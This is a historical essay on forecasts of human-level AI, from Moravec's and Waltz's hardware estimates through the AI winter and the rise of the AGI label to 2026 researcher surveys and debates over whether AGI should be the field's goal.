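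Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, compared human vision with the PDP-10, the standard computer for AI research:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million points.
2. The part of the brain that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as detecting edges. He took this to mean a thousand operations on each image.
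3. The eye processes about ten images a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second.
4. A PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was about 1.6 million times too slow.

Moravec lowered the estimated gap to a factor of about 100,000, because a program might not need to apply every operation to every part of a picture. He thought electronics could close even a millionfold gap in ten years, and that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade". His predicted dates changed considerably over the next twenty years.

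| Time of estimate | Operations per second needed | Expected date | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | About 1984 | A project on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| End of the 1970s | Not stated | About 2000 | As much effort as the weapons laboratories made |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | 2020 or 2030 | A computer costing $10,000 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | About 2030 | A personal computer costing $1,000 |

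Moravec's dates moved later partly because he raised his estimate of the brain's power a hundredfold. He also stopped counting on a huge public project and instead waited for the hardware to become cheap, so the rows do not all describe the same event.

Waltz (1988) made a similar calculation in *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*. He was a professor at Brandeis University and worked for the company that made the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 processors. He estimated that $20 million would buy about one four-millionth of the brain's processing power. DARPA's Strategic Computing Program aimed to increase computing power a thousandfold in ten years. If that pace continued, a $20 million computer would match the brain's processing power by 2012.

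Waltz thought affordable memory would take longer. He calculated that enough memory to match the brain would cost about $20 trillion, but the price had been falling tenfold every five years. At that rate it would fall to $20 million in thirty years, so he expected a computer with "the potential to match human intelligence" around 2017.

Waltz's forecast was about hardware, which he thought might be the easiest part of the problem. He wrote that the field had no suitable science of how thinking works, and that human-level AI would take a very long time if current trends continued. He still believed it might arrive "within our lifetimes". He therefore counts only loosely among the people who gave a date for human-level AI.

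Neither man based his forecast on the success of expert systems. Waltz saw no way to extend AI's traditional methods, including the search central to those systems, to humanlike intelligence.

### Narrower goals

Most researchers may have stopped predicting when human-level AI would arrive because the date no longer mattered to their work. If so, they would have kept forecasting the things they were building, and the people who still wanted general intelligence would have kept predicting when it would arrive.

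The 1973 Delphi study fits the first expectation, since its experts readily predicted when AI products would reach the market. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), which records a panel discussion at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, fits it too. Drew McDermott of Yale asked the panel whether businesses and the military expected too much, whether researchers were to blame, and whether sponsors would keep paying for pure research. No one on the panel gave a date for human-level AI and no one in the audience asked for one, though one person asked whether AI would become a commercial success within ten to fifteen years.

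Only some of the researchers who kept the broader goal gave usable dates for reaching it. Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted a program with human breadth and published a schedule. Moravec wanted robots that could do everything people do, and he gave dates too. McCarthy and Minsky also kept the goal but offered no usable date in the 1970s. Narrower goals can explain why someone building a program for breathing tests did not predict human-level AI, but not why McCarthy's estimate ranged from five to 500 years.

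### Lessons from failed forecasts

There is good evidence that older researchers were the most cautious and that they pointed to earlier failures, as we would expect if failed predictions had taught researchers to be careful. Crevier wrote that older researchers gradually realized during the 1970s that their schedule had been far too optimistic, and that in the 1980s some of them warned younger colleagues against overclaiming.

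Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, gave such a warning in the 1982 Fortune article. He said that when funding was scarce, researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He feared that the new fad would create romantic expectations and then great disappointment, as had happened before.

Winston remembered financial pressure making researchers promise more, which also complicates the idea that it made them modest. Similarly, Moravec argued in his 1976 essay that researchers had stopped discussing how inadequate their computers were, partly because they feared AI would look impractical and lose funding. He was making a case for faster computers, so he had a reason to stress this. But in both accounts, concern about funding discouraged researchers from sharing bad news rather than from making bold claims.

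At the 1984 panel, Drew McDermott described "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. His Yale colleague Roger Schank recalled that Charniak had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he could probably do it all in ten years, but by 1984 he thought he might not manage it in fifty.

Schank complained that expectations were too low, because researchers had forgotten that they were there to do science and were nowhere near a solution. He said that too many people were building products and fewer were working on the hard problems.

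Outsiders also remembered the old predictions. A writer discussing Japan's Fifth Generation project in The New York Review of Books recalled Simon and Newell's 1957 claim about the range of the human mind, and called the ambition as absurd as it had been twenty-five years earlier. In 1988, Stephen Graubard, who edited the issue of the journal Daedalus that contained Waltz's article, wrote in its preface that early AI researchers had made themselves "hostage to critics" by suggesting that quick success was likely.

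However, failed predictions only partly explain why talk of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect faded after about 1973. Simon's ten-year predictions had failed by then, but the broader forecasts had not yet come due. Researchers must also have been learning from their own work.

Danny Hillis, who later designed the Connection Machine, recalled visiting MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, when it was growing very fast, and wondering whether general-purpose intelligence might be close. When he joined the laboratory as a graduate student a few years later, the methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems. Someone who had seen this might not give a date for general AI because they now thought the problem was harder, whether or not they also feared embarrassment.

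Not all researchers were cautious, at least in conversation. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University told the 1984 panel that only five years earlier, AI people had gone around saying they were going to clone the human mind. Such remarks rarely reached print, so the published record probably makes researchers of the late 1970s look more cautious than they were.

### The bust of the late 1980s

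Drew McDermott also described a worst case to the panel. He said that within five years the military's self-driving vehicles might fail, every new AI company might collapse, and researchers might hurriedly rename their projects. Some people were already calling this possibility an "AI winter". McDermott thought it was unlikely, but much of it happened.

In Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes the collapse. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle project at the end of 1987, and the market for expert-system software did not last. By 2010, English-language texts mentioned AI less than a third as often as they had at the peak. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, from 1995 to 2010. Neural network researchers often used other names for their field, such as machine learning or pattern recognition.

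Predicted dates for human-level AI had already been rare for more than a decade when the bust began in 1987, which suggests that the bust did not cause the reluctance to forecast. In the collection Muehlhauser examined, such dates became more common after the bust, though mainly because of people outside the academic mainstream.

The bust may still have prolonged the caution. A scientist who avoids the words "artificial intelligence" in a grant application is unlikely to predict human-level AI in the same document. But even the renaming began before the bust. At the 1984 panel, an audience member from a large company said its small AI group was already replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop "AI".

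The unease lasted a long time, whatever its cause. *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019), a blog post written 35 years after the panel, reprints some of the remarks because they still described the feelings of many AI researchers.

### Smaller academic claims

Specialisation could also have discouraged forecasts by rewarding researchers for small, achievable results. If so, we would expect people outside universities to have made more of the bold predictions, and academics to have been willing to give dates when asked.

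Schank offered some support for this in 1984. He had heard that the conference was accepting only completed scientific work, but he did not know whether this was true. Such a rule would have excluded unformed ideas and gradual additions to earlier projects. He also worried that new students would think a doctorate meant building another expert system. A student could write such a thesis without saying anything about general intelligence.

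Most of the bold forecasters of the 1990s worked outside the AI mainstream. AI researchers gave dates in later surveys, but their answers do not suggest that academics had been hiding early dates. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares survey answers with public statements by similar kinds of people, and the survey dates tended to be roughly a decade later. For example, the median date was 2062 among the AI researchers Alexander Kruel interviewed and 2051 in public statements by AI researchers. This again suggests that optimists were more likely to volunteer a prediction.

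Universities did not stop Moravec or Waltz from publishing their estimates either. Moravec recalled that his colleagues objected to his estimate of the necessary computing power because it seemed "horribly pessimistic".

Specialisation and narrower goals would have had nearly the same effect, so they are hard to separate. A student might have worked on a medical program because it suited a career or because it was useful. There is better evidence for a change in goals, because researchers and sponsors described it openly. Claims that academic rewards discouraged forecasts depend mostly on inference and on Schank's complaint.

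### The return of forecasting

In the 1990s, a group of futurists interested in the technological singularity, a period of extremely rapid change that might follow once machines could improve themselves, began to discuss dates for human-level AI on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and, later, SL4. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030. This was close to Good's idea of 1959, but the new forecasters had thirty more years of data on computers.

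The inventor Ray Kurzweil also used hardware trends, arguing in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* in about 1992 that the number of computing elements and the speed of each were both doubling every 18 months. A computer built like a neural network would therefore become four times as powerful in that time, and about a thousand times as powerful in seven and a half years, so he expected a personal machine to match the brain's processing capacity by 2012. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines with the necessary power in the 2020s, and argued that AI programs tended to improve at the same pace as researchers got faster hardware.

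Forecasters in the dataset expected human-level AI about equally far in the future before and after 2000, so they did not become steadily more cautious. The only exceptions were the six predictions made before 1980, which all put human-level AI less than the typical 30 years away. AI Impacts put the probability of this happening by chance at 1.6%, the same as getting six heads in a row.

Surveys returned in 2005. AI Impacts gives the median dates by which respondents thought human-level AI was more likely than not.

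| Survey | Main respondents | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | People mostly outside AI | 2085 |
| AI@50, 2006 | AI researchers and others | 2056 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | AGI researchers | 2040 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | AGI researchers and others | 2050 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | AI researchers | 2062 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | AGI researchers | 2031 |

Respondents who worked on AGI gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers. They may have known more about the problem, but people who expect success soon are also more likely to choose that work. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, surveyed people at its own conference on the effects of AGI, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*. Such a sample is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general expect.

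Later surveys recruited researchers based on their publications rather than their attendance at a conference on AGI. One published in 2017 reached 1,634 authors and received 352 replies, about 21%. The questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers who dismissed the question may have been less likely to reply, although many of those who didn't reply were probably just busy.

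*When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* summarizes AI Impacts' 2023 survey of machine learning researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, twelve years earlier than in the 2022 survey. But for "full automation of labor", meaning machines that outperform people in every occupation, the date was 2116.

A machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the second date should not be much later than the first. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view. It also makes the twelve-year change harder to interpret, because the wording of the question affected the answers far more than the year in which AI Impacts asked it.

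### Norms and capabilities

By November 2026, public forecasts had become much more specific. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind that autumn and published several other people's predictions.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About a 20% chance before 2029 |
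| Daniel Kokotajlo | The same intelligence explosion | More than a 50% chance before 2029 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, if nobody slows development | A one in three chance within a year |

The forecasts of Erdil and Kokotajlo, who both study the future of AI, come from a discussion in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his in an interview, Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 are forecasts of different events. Full automation may require robots, factories and new laws as well as capable programs.

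Forecasting may have returned because people felt freer to make predictions, or because AI could do more. The order of events suggests that it returned before AI's abilities changed. The futurists of the 1990s and the surveys from 2005 came well before large language models, and the people who asked for dates were often worried about the effects of advanced AI. In 2016, Muehlhauser still called the subject a "small field" on Coefficient Giving's website, and traced much of it to a few groups and individuals, including Kurzweil and Moravec. Faster hardware had encouraged some of them, but AI programs were still far from general.

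AI's growing capabilities better explain why the dates moved closer in 2026. In an earlier interview, Patel gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He changed his view after watching AI's progress in subjects where a computer can check the answer and considering what this meant for AI research. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months.

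Patel had not always been so enthusiastic. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he pointed out that he had spent about a year and a half arguing that AI models were less productive because they lacked basic abilities to learn.

Others changed their forecasts at about the same time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that many people were reconsidering their dates after a report by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI. METR had spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic, and Patel cited its findings as evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. People may also have influenced one another, since several prominent forecasters revised their dates within a few weeks.

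The change also reached people who did not expect superintelligence soon. Erdil was one of the more cautious forecasters, but he still gave a year for one event and a probability for another. An earlier podcast with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. The title is not a precise forecast from either guest, but Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation was only 14 years away in November 2026.

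## How general AI became an open research goal again

McCarthy worked towards general AI for decades without predicting when it would arrive. By the early 2000s, some people who shared this goal thought the name "artificial intelligence" no longer described it, because most of the field worked on one kind of task at a time. They chose a new name, and some of them later founded companies to pursue the goal.

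### The AGI label

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. He used the phrase only in passing, and the people who popularized it did not know of his article.

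The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was preparing a book with Cassio Pennachin under the working title "Real AI", he recalled in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He dropped that title as too provocative, since narrow AI is real too, and asked friends for ideas. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later cofounded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Part of the appeal was that psychologists already used "general intelligence" for whatever underlies a person's performance across many mental tests. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel wrote that he did not love the phrase but thought it better than the alternatives. He dates the book to 2005 there, while others date it to 2007.

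*Artificial General Intelligence or AGI* (2024) quotes Goertzel and Pennachin's reason for the name "artificial general intelligence". They wanted to separate their work from "run-of-the-mill" AI research because they explicitly aimed to build general intelligence in the short term. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the term became popular among computer scientists frustrated with what they saw as a narrowing field. In 1961, Minsky had written about machines surpassing people in general intelligence without using a separate name for that research.

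### Accounts of stigma

Goertzel and Pennachin acknowledged at the time that work on AGI had "gotten a bit of a bad reputation". Goertzel later recalled having to look for people who were doing relevant research and willing to contribute to a book on AGI, although the reaction to its title was generally positive.

Founders of the best-known AGI companies describe stronger hostility. Legg told MIT Technology Review in October 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on the "lunatic fringe". He said that people at conferences were still rolling their eyes when he and his colleagues started DeepMind in 2010. Sam Altman, a cofounder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2023 that people thought he and his cofounders were insane when they announced at the end of 2015 that OpenAI would work on AGI.

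Both men were speaking years later, after their companies had succeeded, and founders look better if they seem to have believed in an idea when few others did. Goertzel and Pennachin's remark is better evidence because they made it before anyone knew whether the work would succeed, and it did not help their project.

Some academics also describe a reluctance to discuss general AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, assembled 24 experienced researchers to study the future of AI research. Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell led a chapter of the resulting report, AAAI (2025). They write that over-promising had caused several AI "winters", so researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did so instead. Their account supports the founders' claim that general AI was an unwelcome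 subject in much of academic AI, although they describe a reluctance to speculate rather than a refusal to work on it, and they do not single out the failed predictions of the 1960s.

Researchers could still work on general AI and publish about it. During the 1980s, Newell and his colleagues built Soar, which used one reasoning mechanism for every task. AAAI's magazine published Nilsson's employment test for human-level AI in 2005, and in 2012 it published "Mapping the landscape of human-level artificial general intelligence", by a group that included Goertzel. AAAI also ran a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008 and 2009.

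Newell and Nilsson were already eminent, so their freedom is weak evidence of what a graduate student could safely propose. The evidence fits a field in which people could publish on general AI but risked looking unserious if they made it their main work.

### The case for computation

While AGI researchers were looking for a name and an audience, faster computers were changing the technical argument of the 1970s. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that use growing computing power are ultimately the most effective "by a large margin". In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

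He thinks most AI researchers assume, without noticing, that the computing power available to a program is fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to do better. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available. Built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but then progress levels off. The knowledge can also make a program more complicated and less able to benefit from faster machines. The breakthrough eventually comes, he argues, from people who put the extra computing power into search and learning.

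Sutton supports this with four examples.

| Subject | Knowledge that researchers built in | What worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The special structure of the game | Massive, deep search |
| Go | Human understanding and special features of the game, used to avoid search | Search on a large scale, with positions judged by a program that had learned from playing itself |
| Speech recognition | Words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract | Statistical models, then deep learning |
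| Computer vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed features | Deep learning with very few built-in assumptions |

The speech example comes from ARPA's programme of the 1970s, which Sutton describes as a competition that statistical methods won. The result was less clear at the time, but DRAGON's statistical approach prevailed over the following decades, which supports Sutton's argument about the long run.

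Sutton's argument also explains why Feigenbaum could have been right about the computers of 1971. DENDRAL's designers had to produce results on the machines they had, and using chemical knowledge was the easiest way to shorten the search. On Sutton's view, they were wrong if they took this as a lasting fact about intelligence.

Faster computers alone would not have reversed the verdict. If computing power doubled every two years from 1971 to 2019, it grew almost 17-million-fold. That growth would let an unguided search with ten choices at each step go only about seven steps deeper. A program also needs a way to tell which choices are worth exploring. Feigenbaum's group got this knowledge from chemists, while in Sutton's Go example it came from learning. Researchers in the 1970s were right that knowledge narrows a search, but later programs showed that people do not always have to supply it.

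Sutton chose examples that suit his case. A chess or Go program can play itself millions of times and find out immediately whether it won each game, but a medical program cannot try treatments on millions of patients. Some human insight also survived in the vision programs. Sutton notes that they still use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector across a whole image. This builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

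### Knowledge learned from text

Large language models complicate Sutton's contrast between knowledge and computation. They rely on a general learning method and enormous computing power, but they learn mostly from text that people have written. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), most explicit human knowledge is in written text, and until recently no computer could extract it on a large scale. Language models can learn from this text directly, which avoids much of the expert interviewing that caused Feigenbaum's bottleneck.

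A supporter of the knowledge strategy can therefore reply that language models work because they contain so much knowledge. Sutton partly accepts this. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects more from programs that learn from their own experience. He made the same case that summer in a lecture, Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), where he called for moving beyond learning solely from human data. So for Sutton, the success of language models does not settle the argument for either side.

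In Minsky and Papert's terms, a language model belongs to the power strategy of stronger general methods in how its developers build it, but it has much of what the knowledge strategy was meant to provide. Their contrast had combined two questions:

- **Does a program need a great deal of particular knowledge?** Language models suggest that it does, at least if it is to deal with ordinary language and many subjects.
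- **Do people have to decide how to express and organize that knowledge?** Minsky and Papert thought this was the central research problem. Lenat's team spent a person-century on it for Cyc. Language models suggest that a general learning method can do most of this work.

Language models also suggest an answer to Minsky and Papert's worry that each new fact gives a program more to search through. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections in a network, and the words of a question then affect which connections influence the answer. The model does not keep a list of statements and check them one by one.

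A drawback of this approach is that a language model, unlike MYCIN, has no rules to print when a user asks why. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that expert systems did not "hallucinate", or make up false information, as long as their facts and rules were correct and their reasoning was sound. Those conditions were hard to meet. A traceable answer is easier to correct, but it can still be wrong, as MYCIN's was when it followed its rules in McCarthy's cholera case.

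Text also leaves out what experts have never written down. PUFF's 55 rules came from a specialist and were in no textbook, and MYCIN's prescriptions compared well with those of Stanford's faculty. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that expert systems could capture only the shallowest and most regular layer of expertise, because the rest cannot be put into rules. The paper cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. If Polanyi was right, a program that learns only from what people have written will miss some expertise too.

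Knowledge engineering has returned partly for this reason. *BC Protocol* (2026) proposes structured conversations between two experts to produce training examples for language models. According to the paper, the 1980s approach failed because experts had to translate their judgment into if-then rules and because the programs that used those rules were brittle. Now experts can explain their reasoning step by step in ordinary language, and the model can learn directly from the explanation. Experts no longer have to translate their judgment into rules, but they still have to put it into words, which Feigenbaum had found was often the hardest part.

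Many researchers also doubted that learning would be enough. In the survey included in AAAI's study, slightly more than half of the respondents answered the questions on reasoning. Of these, 61.8% thought that at least 50% of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules or logic, as expert systems did. Half of a set of techniques is hard to define, so the figure is best read as a sign that many respondents expected the older methods to remain important.

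### What AAAI's survey asked about AGI

The same survey has become a standard source for the claim that researchers do not want to pursue AGI. It had 475 respondents, of whom about 20% were students. Two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, quote its two best-known results:

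- 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.
- 77% gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to the direct pursuit of AGI.

The percentages may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Only 31%, or about 147 people, answered the questions on AI in robots and other physical bodies. If a similar number answered the AGI questions, 23% would be about 34 people. People with the strongest views for or against AGI were probably the most likely to answer them.

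The question about priorities is also weak evidence of opposition to general AI. Someone who wanted AGI could easily choose an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, since few people would say they wanted AGI whatever the risk. AAAI concluded more cautiously that there was no consensus on AGI as the primary goal, and *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* repeats that passage. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that only a minority of respondents wanted to halt AGI research. Most opposed a halt or thought nobody could enforce it.

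The 76% result is about whether scaling will work, and a person can expect scaling to fail and still want AGI by another route, as McCarthy did when he rejected faster computers and bigger neural networks in 2004. Russell, quoted in TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, complained of vast investment in scaling without comparable investment in understanding. The survey also came before AI's advances of 2026, which led Patel and others to expect superintelligence much sooner.

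O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey is much larger, with 4,260 responses from people who had recently published AI papers. In the summer of 2024, they asked respondents what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named a threat to humanity's existence, and O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. That conclusion does not follow from the answers, because someone could expect a superintelligence and worry more about who controls it. The answers do suggest that the public debate about AGI has not reflected what most researchers think about from day to day.

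### Whether AGI should be the goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) made the most direct case against AGI as a shared aim in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a paper at a leading machine learning conference. They argued that the term makes it harder to choose good goals. One problem is that people who use it assume they want the same thing. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But reporters found that under its agreement with Microsoft, AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

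They also describe a "generality debt", which builds up when researchers promise a general tool and put off deciding what it is for. They list eight meanings of generality in machine learning, two of them from a 1965 paper by Newell and George Ernst. A program may be general because it accepts problems stated in a general language, or because it represents them internally in a general way. GPS was general in roughly these senses but still could not handle most problems. This earlier work supports their point that researchers need to define "general" before they can measure progress towards it.

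Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to set many specific goals, pursue several approaches to each, and let more disciplines and communities help choose the goals. Their demand for specific goals resembles Heilmeier's in the 1970s, although they do not make that comparison and would not leave the choice to a military sponsor. They cite the expert-systems "bubble" as a case in which industry put everything into one approach while researchers neglected deep learning. In their account, the danger was too little variety, which could occur with a general goal as easily as with a narrow one.

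They consider the reply that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. They admit they cannot rule this out, but think the term has gathered too many utopian and dystopian associations for a careful definition to help. This argument is as much about the label as the aim, so a researcher could accept it and still want to build a machine that can do whatever people can.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, object to generality itself in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that people are not general either. Evolution made people good at the tasks they needed to survive, and people overlook the tasks they are bad at. An ordinary computer can beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, so in their view he seems brilliant only because other people are so bad at it.

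Their argument for specialists rests partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. They also argue that a system with limited energy and computing power will do better if it concentrates on a few tasks. Their example is AlphaFold, a program that made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its developers designed it for that purpose. They conclude that the same AI should not both predict protein shapes and fold laundry.

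The DENDRAL group also began from the limits of human generality in 1971, when it described people as weak and shallow outside their specialties. Goldfeder and colleagues do not cite that paper, and they disagree with it about the need for specialist knowledge. They accept Sutton's argument and expect that the builders of a protein program will need to know less and less about proteins, but they still think the program should work only on proteins. The DENDRAL group had linked specialist programs to specialist knowledge, but a program can learn its own knowledge and still be narrow.

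They also note that some large models send each input to a specialized part of the network. This looks much like the "big switch hypothesis" of 1971, though they do not make that comparison either. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a switch between expert systems would need nearly all of common knowledge. In these models, training produces both the switch and the specialized parts, so nobody has to write that knowledge down. The resulting system looks general from the outside, which weakens the case for building separate programs.

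Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. Hassabis described the brain as extremely general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

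That reply is sound, but it doesn't rule out human-level AI, which only has to handle the range of tasks that people can do. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule it out either, because the theorem covers all possible problems, and the problems people care about have much in common. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can learn to outperform people at any human task and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They reject the idea of one program that does everything, but their goal is much broader than that of the people who built PUFF.

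The largest laboratories still state AGI as their aim. *Expert Survey* (2025) collects remarks by three company heads. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2024 that there were fewer and fewer convincing reasons why AGI would not arrive in the next few years. In 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Hassabis thought it was probably three to five years away. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind justified pursuing AGI by arguing that its benefits, such as higher living standards and deeper knowledge, outweigh the risks if developers take appropriate precautions. All three companies need investors and staff who believe the goal is worthwhile and within reach.

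Some people want narrower AI because they take these statements seriously. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes that society should close off AGI and superintelligence that people cannot control, and keep building AI that remains a human tool. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers, signed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. These campaigners favour narrow programs because they fear that general intelligence may soon be possible, whereas researchers in the 1970s turned to narrow programs largely because they could be useful while general intelligence was out of reach.
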